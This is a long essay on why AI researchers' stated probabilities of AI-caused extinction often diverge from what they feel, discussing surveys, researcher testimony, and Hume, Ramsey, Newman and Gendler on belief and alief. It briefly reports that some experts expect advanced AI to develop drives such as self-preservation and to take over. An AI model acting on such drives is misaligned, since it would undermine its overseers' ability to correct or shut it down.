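# The gap between stated probabilities of AI catastrophe and felt belief

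## What researchers say and what they report feeling

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence believe that it may cause human extinction or a disaster of similar size. They often estimate the probability, and their estimates are often 10 percent or more. Some also say that the danger does not feel real to them, or that it came to feel real only years after they had accepted the argument for it.

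Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described his own experience in a 2023 essay on how people come to worry about the subject. He laughed when he first heard of the risk in 2013, from a member of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Later he talked to more people and read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass human intelligence. He found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but emotionally it "didn't feel real".

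Carlsmith's explanation has to do with mental images. When he thought about nuclear war he saw flames and charred cities, and when he thought about pandemics he saw hazmat suits and people coughing blood. For AI he had only nano-bots, which he was not good at imagining. One night at the institute, where he worked in 2017 and 2018, he asked a passer-by in the kitchen how he should picture an AI killing them. The man replied "whirling knives", which did not help much. "I had the concepts," Carlsmith writes, but "I didn't have the 'actually' part."

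He was not alone in this. As he took up the topic in earnest, he met some people who were "viscerally freaked-out" or depressed, and many more who were neither. They accepted the argument intellectually but still expected, at a gut level, that normal life would go on. He did not think they were protecting their mental health, or at least not very consciously. At the time, he saw the mismatch as a possible reason to doubt the argument, because gut feelings can be smarter than explicit reasoning. He has since come to trust his gut less on this subject, but he still thinks that people who say they believe something and neither feel nor act like it should stop and wonder. Much of the later dispute is about which of these two reactions was better.

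Writers on AI risk often talk about believing "in the gut." Felt belief, as used here, means the same thing, a belief that comes with emotion and a sense of reality.

### What the numbers refer to

A person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is usually called p(doom), after the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. Scribner reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, September 2026) that questions about p(doom) were increasing after public warnings from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

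Individual estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects some from secondary sources: 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46 percent for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, 20 percent for the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and less than 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer. These figures are not directly comparable, because some speakers mean extinction by "doom" and others mean a permanent loss of human control. The figures in the news in 2026 have the same problem. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three of them. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent and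 named no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Ranking the three by pessimism would require an estimate from each for the same time span and under the same assumptions.

Some of the spread is still real disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in one regarded future AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The sample is small, only a tenth of those Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the survey is better evidence that the division exists than of how many people are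 on each side.

The broadest figures come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a survey run since 2016. It came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, and about 10 percent responded. Respondents' mean probability of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (the 2023 round's wording) was 18.3 percent, and the median was 10 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent put the probability at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher.

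The median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small share of respondents change their answers.

AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which it drew its addresses. Those researchers' feelings have attracted the most attention in 2026. People who object to the survey may also be missing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the invitations obscured the topic so that interest in it would not decide who took part, but people could still drop out once they saw the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to answer it because many of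 the questions seemed to him to assume the "AI-doomer" perspective, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported.

Wording also matters, sometimes a great deal. In the 2024 round, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but gave the automation of every occupation even odds only by 2098. AI Impacts is not sure why. For p(doom), the choice of event and respondents seems to matter more than small changes in phrasing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where organisers asked the audience a nearly identical question, with the word "unimpeded" added in a parenthesis. The mean answer before the event was about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023, probably in large part because people who attend such an event are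 already interested in the risk. The same figure can also refer to very different disasters. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10 percent chance that all humans die and, from a survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a 10 percent chance of an event that could be thousands of times smaller.

| Respondents | Event | Time span | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Mean 18.3%, median 10% | Portfolio |
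| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | None | Mean 16.2%, median 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction | 100 years | Mean 14.4% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Audience at a Harvard event | As in the first row, with "unimpeded" added | None | Mean 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| More than 270 AI experts | Over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | Five years | 10% | NDTV |

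### From numbers to feelings

None of these figures measures fear. AI Impacts came closer by asking how much concern various scenarios warrant over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of respondents thought AI helping to spread false information warrants substantial or extreme concern, and 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But a person can judge that concern is warranted without feeling any.

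Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers instead stated their concerns about AI in their own words. Only 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. This need not contradict the AI Impacts figures, since someone may give extinction a 10 percent chance but worry more about deepfakes day to day, which would be one form of the gap. However, the two surveys used different samples, so they cannot show that any particular researcher does both.

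Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has both estimated the risk of an AI takeover and tried to help people feel it. In a television interview in April 2025, he gave a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" and called it a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He said the best way to understand the danger emotionally is to think of somebody who owns a very cute tiger cub, and who should worry unless they can be very sure that it will not want to kill them when it grows up.

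The image uses a familiar animal that everyone knows how to fear, unlike Carlsmith's nano-bots. It also shows that something can be dangerous even if it looks harmless now, as the cub does. But "You should worry" is advice to an audience, and it doesn't reveal how much Hinton himself worries. Neither do his remarks of September 2026, when he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported. This does not revise the earlier figure, which concerned a takeover and had no time limit. Calling an estimate reasonable also commits him to less than offering it as his own would.

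Others do report strong feelings, though not always fear. Nolan writes that Bengio has said he feels guilt for his part in inventing deep learning. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, says that company executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press while "I hear the same people express fear privately." If he is right, some executives sound calmer in public than they feel. He does not name them, though, and he was making a public case for alarm when he said it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger supporting him: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger affirms a belief here without mentioning a feeling.

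The evidence about feeling is mostly testimony from people who chose to write or speak. Carlsmith's essay is unusually precise, but he wrote it up to ten years after the events, and his "lots of people" is from memory rather than a count. Researchers who never noticed a mismatch have little reason to write about one, and some of those who were most afraid may have left the field or kept quiet. Recorded interviews have a similar bias. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of the large AI companies. It acknowledges that it found them through its own contacts, that mainly people with something to say agreed, and that members of safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Such testimony can establish that the gap occurs, but not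 how common it is.

### Saying, believing, feeling and doing

The cases so far mix together what a person says, believes, feels and does. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A p(doom) of 10 percent reports a credence of 0.1 if the speaker is candid and has a settled credence. Some critics doubt that speakers are candid. Even an honest speaker may have no precise credence behind the number, as Hinton's "wild guess" suggests.

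Any of the four can change without the others. In his first years, Carlsmith had considerable credence in the danger but little feeling about it. The executives Coxon describes have the feeling but leave it out of what they say. People's actions depend on what they think those actions will achieve as well as on how likely they think the danger is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he considers absurdly high, and he stays at the company. SMARTmania reports that he told Palisade he would leave if he did not believe his work lowers the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Neither man's choice shows how likely he thinks the danger is, let alone how he feels about it.

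A hypothetical example makes the four easier to distinguish. A researcher says there is a 30 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. She took a pay cut to work on AI safety. She sleeps well and saves for retirement, though she once wept after trying a new model.

Her stated probability of 30 percent is clear and not eccentric. It is above the average in the AI Impacts survey and below Irving's figure, even allowing for the different questions. Her credence may well be 0.3. The pay cut is some evidence that she means the number, although people also take pay cuts for interesting work and good colleagues. She feels calm on almost every night of the year, but one evening does not fit that pattern.

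Her retirement fund is weaker evidence against her than it seems. By her own figure, there is a 70 percent chance that AI does not cause extinction in the next ten years. If she ignores what might happen after that, each pound she saves for old age keeps seven tenths of the value it would otherwise have for her. That is a reason to save somewhat less than her friends do, but not to stop saving. Her sound sleep and single evening of tears are harder to explain. If her credence was 30 percent both in the week before she tried the new model and in the week after, the tears came from a change in something else.

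## Degree of belief and strength of feeling

The researcher's tears suggest that she may have believed something lower while she was calm, even though she said 30 percent all along, and that the new model then raised her belief to 30 percent. That would make sense if feeling is part of what makes a belief strong, which philosophers have disputed since at least the eighteenth century.

### Belief as a livelier idea

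In *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked how believing a claim differs from merely understanding it. If someone tells him that Julius Caesar died in his bed, Hume doesn't believe it, but he fully understands it, so he must have the same ideas in mind as the speaker. He concluded that belief is a manner of having an idea, not an extra idea. He thought an idea could vary only in its "force and vivacity" and remain the same idea, as a shade of colour can grow brighter and stay the same shade. He defined a belief as a lively idea associated with a present impression, where an impression is something a person actually senses or feels, as opposed to its fainter copy in thought.

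He illustrates this with two people who read the same book, one as a romance and the other as a true history. Both understand every sentence the same way, but the one who reads it as history enters more deeply into the characters' concerns and even imagines their faces. Carlsmith, in his first years with the AI argument, sounds much like the one who reads the book as a romance.

Because of this liveliness, Hume thought, believing that a pain is coming moves a person somewhat as the pain itself would, though less. On this view, someone who affirms that a catastrophe is coming but is unmoved by it at best half believes it. Hume reasoned similarly about religion. Sensible Catholics of his day condemned the St Bartholomew's Day massacre as barbarous, yet they consigned its Protestant victims to eternal punishment without a qualm. He inferred that they did not really believe what they said about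 the afterlife. He also noticed that people enjoy terrifying sermons, although nobody enjoys terror in everyday life, and he attributed the enjoyment to a lack of belief.

Hume also thought that feelings influence beliefs. A coward, who is easily frightened, readily accepts every report of danger. If that is right, a fright can raise someone's p(doom) without any new evidence, and strong feeling is no better a guide to the danger than calm.

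Hume soon qualified the theory. A poem can stir a reader more than a work of history, even though the reader believes only the history. In an appendix, he added that the force of belief is "not to be measur'd by the apparent agitation of the mind". Jacovides (2024) argues in *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief* that the appendix retracts the claim that perceptions of the same object differ only in vivacity, and treats the vivacity of belief as different in kind. Hume also allowed that a person can be fully convinced of something remote or unfamiliar even though the idea of it has less force, much as we judge a man twenty feet away to be as tall as one at ten. He limited this to opinions that admit of no doubt, so it does not directly cover a belief that there is a 30 percent chance of extinction.

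### What a person would risk

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey rejected the idea that a degree of belief is the intensity of a feeling of conviction. He objected that nobody knows how to put numbers on such intensities and, more seriously, that the beliefs we hold most firmly often come with almost no feeling at all. Someone who sits down on a chair, for example, feels no surge of confidence that it will bear her weight.

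A defender of Hume can reply that he meant firmness, not excitement, and that the belief about the chair is firm and steady. This saves the definition, but if a firm belief can involve so little excitement, the researcher's sound sleep no longer counts against her belief. Feeling can also persist without belief. Hume remarked that after a death the servants still imagine the dead man in his chamber, a reaction that the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" would now cover.

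Ramsey's alternative was to measure a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. *The Next Swan*, an essay on his philosophy, describes degree of belief, in his sense, as the strength of a tendency to produce actions. Ramsey held that a belief can have this tendency without ever leading to an action, just as a lump of arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, whether or not anyone does. In his view people are in a sense betting all the time. A traveller who sets off for the station, for example, is betting that the train will run.

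A bet on rain shows how the measure works. A woman will pay at most £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. At that price she gains £70 if it rains and loses £30 if it doesn't, so she considers the bet fair if her credence in rain, *p*, satisfies 70*p* = 30(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.3. The result is the same whether she is anxious about the rain or bored by it.

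Ramsey thought cash bets were a sound way to measure belief in principle, but a rough one. An extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people dislike betting whatever the odds. His full theory therefore replaces money with the value a person places on whole outcomes, which he derived from her preferences among gambles. To set up this scale, he needed one "ethically neutral" proposition, whose truth makes no difference to her in itself, such as the result of a coin toss. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a newer theorem of the same kind that drops this requirement.

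### A bet that nobody can collect

Now suppose the ticket pays £100 if AI causes human extinction within ten years. An observer can't infer someone's credence in extinction from the price at which they would buy or sell it. The ticket is worthless both to a buyer who gives extinction a 1 percent chance and to one who gives it 99 percent, since neither could ever spend the winnings. A seller who is sure of extinction and one who thinks it impossible would both sell the ticket for a penny, because neither expects to be alive and have to pay out.

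The researcher has to be paid before the outcome is known. Someone who doubts the danger could pay her now, and she could repay a larger sum in ten years if humanity still exists. Real bets about AI have also taken this form. Ignoring interest, she would expect to break even if she received £70 now and owed £100 later, because she gives herself a 70 percent chance of having to repay. But those terms are also a ten-year loan at about 3.6 percent a year, which plenty of people with no fear of AI would accept.

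An observer would therefore have to know the highest interest rate she would accept if AI posed no danger. Suppose it is 5 percent a year. She would then want at least £61 today for a promise to pay £100 in ten years. If she puts the chance of extinction by then at 30 percent, she should accept seven tenths of that, about £43, which amounts to borrowing at nearly 9 percent. An impatient person or someone with an urgent bill to pay might accept the same terms, since the rate people accept depends on their other reasons for wanting money now as well as on their credence.

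Another of Ramsey's examples looks better suited to extinction. A traveller at a crossroads thinks he has probably picked the right road, and sees a man across the fields who could tell him for certain. How far he would walk to ask depends on how much he doubts his choice. If reaching the right place is worth £50 more to him than reaching the wrong one, and he would accept at most £15 worth of trouble to ask, his credence that he is on the wrong road is 15/50, or 0.3. He takes the trouble beforehand, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can collect winnings afterwards.

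The researcher's pay cut resembles this detour but reveals much less about her degree of belief. The traveller knows that the man will put him right, whereas the researcher can at best hope to lower the chance of extinction by a small amount. The cut is worth taking if it costs her less than that amount multiplied by how much she thinks is at stake. Her 30 percent is not part of this calculation. A colleague who puts the chance at 3 percent, but thinks his work would lower it by the same amount, has just as good a reason to take the cut. The sacrifice is therefore evidence that she thinks the danger is real and that she can do something about it, but poor evidence that her credence is 30 percent rather than 3 percent.

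On Ramsey's view, her credence can still be real despite this, just as arsenic is poisonous even when nobody eats it. But it does mean outsiders will often have to take her word for the number.

### Accepting a truth and grasping it

Ramsey's method measures how strong a belief is, but it doesn't describe what changed for Carlsmith when the danger began to feel real. *Notional and Real Assent*, a chapter of John Henry Newman's *A Grammar of Assent* (1870), offers a description. Newman, an English theologian who later became a cardinal, separated accepting a proposition from the way a person apprehends it. A person's assent is notional when the proposition stands for abstractions in her mind, and real when it stands for things she has experienced or can picture.

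John Locke had held that assent runs from full assurance down to doubt and distrust, as Gifford Archives' *Degrees of Assent* recounts. Newman replied that assent itself has no degrees, but that apprehension varies and people mistake a faint apprehension for a weak assent. For example, anyone who follows the calculation can accept that the stars are billions of miles away, but hardly anyone can apprehend a billion. In Newman's terms, most people who accept the statement assent to its truth without really taking in what it states.

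For Newman, someone who thinks an event likely assents completely to its being probable, rather than partly to the event itself. An April 1870 review in The Spectator gave the example of a physician, who on this view assents to the probability of his patient's recovery, not doubtfully to the recovery. Newman called such assents opinions and classed them all as notional, because "probable" is an abstract word.

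A p(doom) estimate such as "There is a 30 percent chance of extinction" is an opinion in Newman's sense, and by his definition nobody can give it a real assent. People can picture the catastrophe or picture themselves alive in ten years, but they cannot picture a 30 percent probability. Any strong feeling the researcher has is probably a response to one of those two pictures rather than to the probability.

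Newman also described how a notional assent becomes real. In Project Gutenberg's edition of the book, his first political example is a letter by the Duke of Wellington about the weakness of Britain's defences. Nobody disputed the letter, but nothing came of it at first. Eleven years later, after an attempt on the life of Napoleon III, French colonels turned their anger on Britain. The public began to imagine what Wellington had described, and volunteers formed military units. Newman treated this as a change in the imagination, since people had accepted the facts from the start. But the colonels' anger was also new evidence of a threat from France. Even a calm reader of Wellington's letter would have had reason to raise her estimate of the danger, so the example does not cleanly separate feeling a danger from learning more about it.

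### Ivan Ilyich and Caius

A better test would be a case with almost no new evidence about the general truth, and Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilych* (1886) contains a famous one. Ivan Ilych, a judge with a fatal illness, remembers a syllogism from a school logic book: Caius is a man, men are mortal, therefore Caius is mortal. It had always seemed to him correct about Caius, who was "man in the abstract", but not about himself. He had been little Vanya, with a mother whose silk dress rustled and a striped leather ball whose smell he loved. "It cannot be that I ought to die," he thinks, although deep down he knows that he is dying.

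Newman's distinction fits the first half of this very well. Ivan accepts mortality as a truth about men in general, and Newman held that any proposition that isn't about individuals is notional. "Humanity may go extinct" is as general as the sentence about Caius. It entails that the speaker and everyone she knows would die, but she can accept it for years without thinking about any of them in particular.

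The fit is also less exact because Ivan may have lacked the belief that he would die, rather than holding it faintly. He had never counted the syllogism as applying to him. Ramsey's approach suggests distinguishing the two by asking whether Ivan would have bought life insurance or made a will while still healthy. If he had done both, he would have been betting on his own mortality, even if it seemed unreal to him.

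Once the illness takes hold, death is no longer too abstract for Ivan. He goes back to court to keep the thought away, but the pain in his side brings it back in the middle of the proceedings. He quarrels with his family over where to put the photograph albums, and is glad of the quarrel because it hides death from him for a while. According to the notes in University of Minnesota Libraries' *The Russian and English texts of “The Death of Ivan Ilich”*, the italicised "It" that comes and stares at him is death, not the pain. He can do nothing about it except look and suffer. Newman had allowed for this, since he held that a vivid image moves people to act only if it engages a hope, fear or affection that action could serve.

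### The week of the new model

The three philosophers would interpret the researcher's evening of tears differently. Hume's original theory implies that she believed in the danger more that night than she had the week before, and that her usual calm shows she does not fully hold the credence she states. But his theory also predicts some calm, though probably less than she has. When he discusses chances, he imagines a die with one mark on four faces and another on two, and argues that the mind forms a livelier idea of the mark on more faces. At 30 percent, extinction is like the mark on fewer faces, so her idea of survival should be livelier.

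Ramsey would look at what she was prepared to do. Suppose someone had asked her, before and after that evening, for the smallest sum she would take now in return for £100 in ten years. If she said £43 both times, and her attitude to money had not changed, her credence was the same throughout and the tears had another cause. If she said £55 before and £43 after, her earlier credence was closer to 10 percent, and she had been overstating it, as suspected. Whether such a jump would be reasonable is a separate question about how credences should change over time. Asking about the money is a better test than asking how she slept, because her answers could show either that her credence had changed or that it had not.

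Newman's description seems to fit best if her answers do not change. On his account, she accepted the probability all along, and for one evening she also had an image of the catastrophe. Her pay cut is hard for him to explain if she took it before that evening, since he thought that notional assent does not generally affect conduct. He could answer that she took it for some reason other than the probability, perhaps admiration for a colleague or a more vivid fear of some smaller disaster.

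Newman would not have accepted her tears as evidence, however. He insisted that an image can be perfectly distinct and correspond to nothing, so a vivid picture of extinction gives her no reason to raise her estimate. He applied the same rule to the expectation that things will go on as usual. He wrote that people assent more intensely when they have only ever seen an event happen one way, but that this is not a reason for their assent. The researcher has woken up to an ordinary morning every day of her life, which may explain much of her calm without being evidence about the next ten years.

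## Alief: reacting as if the world were safe

A lifetime of ordinary days might give the researcher what Tamar Gendler calls an alief, in this case a tendency to react as if the world were safe. She thinks a person can have an alief while firmly believing the opposite. Her best-known example is the reverse of the researcher's case, because it involves people who are safe but feel in danger.

### The glass walkway

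A glass-floored walkway opened at the Grand Canyon in 2007, extending 70 feet from the rim, some 4,000 feet above the bottom. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) quotes a newspaper report about a visitor who clutched the glass wall with one hand and a security guard with the other, and didn't dare move towards the middle. Gendler argues that such visitors surely believe the walkway will hold, or they would never have stepped onto it. But they also have a reaction that she describes roughly as "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!"

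A typical alief joins a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway these are the sight of a cliff edge, fear, and muscles preparing to retreat. The three tend to arise together because the person's own past experience or her ancestors' has linked them, and something she sees or thinks about can trigger them all. She need not retreat. Gendler's *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), a companion paper, describes an alief as roughly "an innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus". Here the apparent stimulus is a drop, because that is what the glass looks like to the visitor.

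Gendler doesn't think the usual explanations for behaviour that doesn't match a belief account for the visitor's trembling. The visitor isn't deceiving anyone, including herself, and she hasn't forgotten that the walkway is safe, since she readily says that it is. Doubt could explain her hesitation, but Gendler thinks the visitor would tremble even if she were completely certain. Gendler imagines that she herself would cross a similar bridge to rescue her child, and would still shudder despite being "100% certain" of getting to the other side.

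Gendler argues that the visitor's reaction need not come from vividly imagining a fall, drawing on an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. Each participant watched an experimenter pour sugar from one container into two bottles, then labelled one bottle as table sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with the word "not" also placed before a skull and crossbones. Participants were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle, though less so than in an earlier version where the label just read "sodium cyanide". Imagining what the label described would mean imagining a bottle without poison, so Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off the reaction by itself. The experiment is less decisive than she suggests, because a reader may briefly picture poison before taking in the "not", and that picture could leave some unease.

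Desire doesn't do much to explain the visitor's reaction either. Philosophers usually explain an action by combining a belief with a desire. The visitor wants to walk out over the canyon and believes she safely can, so she should go forward. She also wants not to fall, but that gives her no reason to back away from a floor she is sure will hold. In *Gendler on alief*, a review of Gendler's work, Nagel (2011) identifies two features that set alief apart. The representation leads directly to behaviour, without needing a desire, and people don't hold an alief to a standard of accuracy as they would a belief.

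### The walkway reversed

Unlike the visitor, who believes that she is safe but reacts as if she were in danger, the researcher believes that there is a serious danger and reacts, on almost every night of the year, as if she were safe. Bioethics Today's *Welcoming the Concept of Alief to Medical Ethics* describes a similar case, in which a patient accepts what a treatment will lead to but doesn't talk about it or prepare for it, and asks whether such a patient has really understood.

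One of Gendler's lesser-known examples is closer to this than the walkway is. She flew to a meeting in Baltimore without her wallet and had to borrow cash from a friend. While thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the money in. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) describes a man called Ben who learns from an email that a bridge on his route is closed, but drives towards it on each of the next two days. In both cases, a person knows that something has changed but acts as if it hadn't.

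Gendler's account allows for an alief of safety, though a lack of reaction would not count as one, because it represents nothing and readies the person for nothing. She notes in passing that stepping onto an ordinary wooden deck sets off aliefs too, which nobody mentions because they agree with what the person believes. An ordinary street could work in the same way. The researcher sees houses that look as if they will always be there, feels at ease, and starts planning the weekend. Her calm would then be a response to the street, and it would stand out only because she also believes that the houses may be empty in ten years.

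A simpler possibility is that nothing around the researcher sets off any fear. Gendler distinguishes an active alief from one that a person is only disposed to have if she meets the right trigger. The researcher may be disposed to react to AI with terror but almost never meet anything that triggers it. Carlsmith, who had only nano-bots to picture, may have lacked even the disposition.

These two explanations make different predictions. If the street is keeping her calm, she should become uneasy when she is away from everything familiar, even if she sees nothing frightening. If she is calm only because nothing has triggered her fear, she should stay calm there too. Both explanations could be true at once, and nobody seems to have tested this on people who worry about AI.

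Her reaction also conflicts less clearly with her belief. The street is safe tonight, and by her own estimate it will probably be safe in ten years. Gendler distinguishes stepping onto the walkway from playing Russian roulette, where a person takes a real chance and hopes for the best. The researcher's situation is a little like Russian roulette, with roughly the odds of a revolver that has two of its six chambers loaded. Few people could play calmly at those odds, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why she sleeps well. The long delay might explain it, as might the lack of anything to see or hear.

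Levy argues in *Believing in Shmeliefs* that when people say they believe outlandish things, such as that the Earth is flat, what they believe can explain much of their odd behaviour, without any special kind of attitude. The same could be true of the researcher. She believes that something terrible may happen in the next ten years and that she can do nothing more about it tonight, and someone who fully believed that might still sleep.

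Gendler's account explains one contrast in the researcher's life well. Gendler thinks belief is important to the overall control of behaviour but plays a much smaller part from moment to moment than philosophers have assumed. The researcher considered the pay cut before deciding to take it, and could base that decision on her estimate. She doesn't decide how to feel when she turns off the light. Alief explains her pension poorly, because saving for retirement takes forms, instructions and some arithmetic. Glüer and Wikforss warn that if an explanation of action relies on a state too unlike belief, the action no longer looks intentional. That isn't a serious problem for explaining trembling, which is involuntary, but it would be for explaining why someone opens a savings account, which is intentional.

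### Is alief anything new?

Some critics accept all of Gendler's examples but deny that they require a new kind of mental state. The visitor on the walkway sees a drop, fears falling, and has an urge to step back. Psychologists already recognise perception, fear and urges, and different cases may combine these with belief, desire and imagination in different ways. In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum (2013) similarly asks what is left for the alief as a whole to explain, since the fear explains why the visitor feels bad and the urge explains why she backs away.

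Gendler anticipated the objection that an alief is just a bundle of simpler states. She replied that needing three words to describe something doesn't show that it has three separate parts, and that the bundle may even be more basic than the separate beliefs and desires that creatures later develop from it. Nagel more modestly suggests that these reactions may come packaged together by nature, in which case a word for the package is useful even if its contents are familiar. In the AI case, the look of the street, the sense of ease and the habit of planning ahead would then come and go together. If people often had one without the others, the word "alief" would add little.

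Mandelbaum's main argument is a dilemma about what an alief represents. If it represents a complete claim, such as that the bottle contains cyanide, then it looks like an ordinary belief, since beliefs can also come with feelings and urges. Anyone who believed there was a tiger in her bed would be frightened and get ready to run. If an alief is only a string of associated ideas, such as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", Mandelbaum objects that it can't explain why people avoid that particular bottle and not the window or the experimenter's forehead.

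He also argues that these reactions respond to information in a way that a string of associations could not. For example, people will pay extra for clothing that a celebrity they admire has worn, but they offer much less if they hear that it has since been washed. Hardly anyone claims to believe that some essence of the celebrity remains in the cloth, which makes this look like alief, but people seem to be reasoning from that idea together with what they know about washing.

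Mandelbaum therefore suspects that many of these cases involve two contradictory beliefs, one of them unconscious. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, mention his later work with Quilty-Dunn, which explains such mismatches by fragmentation, the idea that the mind keeps some of its beliefs separate from others. On this view, the researcher would believe both that AI may well kill everyone and that life will go on as normal. Schwitzgebel would say that it may not be quite true either that she believes in the danger or that she doesn't.

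A defender of alief can accept that some aliefs represent complete claims, as Gendler's definition allows, and say that they differ from beliefs in what changes them. Helton reports in *The Revisability View of Belief* that many philosophers think a state has to respond to evidence in some way to count as a belief. The visitor's fear doesn't respond to the engineers' calculations, so on this view it isn't a belief that she is in danger. Another defence, *Aliefs are explanatorily valuable*, relies on the standard assumption that a rational person can't hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Mandelbaum rejects that assumption and points out that beliefs can resist evidence too. Members of doomsday cults have become more confident after the predicted date passed without incident.

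He nevertheless thinks stubbornness is the theory's best hope. He would accept alief as a new kind of state if someone produced a case in which new evidence changed a person's belief but not the matching alief.

### What should change an alief

If Gendler is right, repetition should change an alief far more than argument does. She says a person who keeps crossing a glass bridge may get used to it and stop hesitating. She also credits Aristotle with the insight that people become brave by doing brave things, and that they should train their habits to match what they believe on reflection.

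Sensory detail and wording should also matter. Gendler points out that "not poison" and "safe to consume" can set off very different aliefs even in someone who knows that they mean the same thing. Similarly, the phrase "human extinction" may not move the researcher, though the thought of her sister's death would. Experiments on vividness test this more directly.

Nagel describes two experiments that bear on the contrast between argument and repetition. In one, Olson and Fazio (2006) showed White American participants a long stream of images and words with hidden pairings of Black people with positive material and White people with negative material. Participants didn't notice the pattern. Afterwards, they took a rapid test on which people are usually slower to recognise a positive word just after seeing a Black face. They no longer showed this bias, and the change was still present two days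 later. Their answers to questionnaires about race did not differ from those of a control group.

In the other experiment, Gawronski and Strack (2004) got people to express an opinion they did not hold. Those who received only a small payment shifted their stated attitudes towards that opinion, apparently because they had no other way to justify expressing it, but their automatic reactions did not change.

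The two studies show that automatic reactions and stated attitudes can each change without the other. This gives Gendler some support but doesn't meet Mandelbaum's test, because Gawronski and Strack changed people's opinions by making them uncomfortable about their own behaviour, not by giving them evidence. In the laundered clothing case, people did get new information and it changed how they reacted, although a price is a more considered response than a flinch. Gendler also relied on priming experiments, such as one in which people walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing words like "wrinkle" and "bingo". Psychologists have since disputed many results of this kind, so they add little.

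Nagel also questions whether automatic reactions are as insensitive to reality as Gendler claims. In a gambling experiment by Bechara and colleagues, players drew cards from four decks, two of which paid well at first but lost money overall. Before players could say that anything was wrong with the bad decks, they began to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to draw from them. Other psychologists have argued that better questions would have shown that the players knew more than they reported. Either way, the players could react to the danger only because the bad decks had already cost them money. People can't go through extinction and learn from it, so their gut feelings about it are based on much less experience.

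The theory predicts that a persuasive new paper could raise the researcher's estimate from 30 to 40 percent without affecting her sleep. It also fits the evening she wept, if the new model gave her something to see and hear that her usual work doesn't. But it implies that she will get used to the model, as people get used to glass bridges. If she opens it every morning and nothing bad happens, she learns to react calmly. More contact with powerful AI could therefore make her less afraid even as her p(doom) rises.

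### How writers on AI risk use the word

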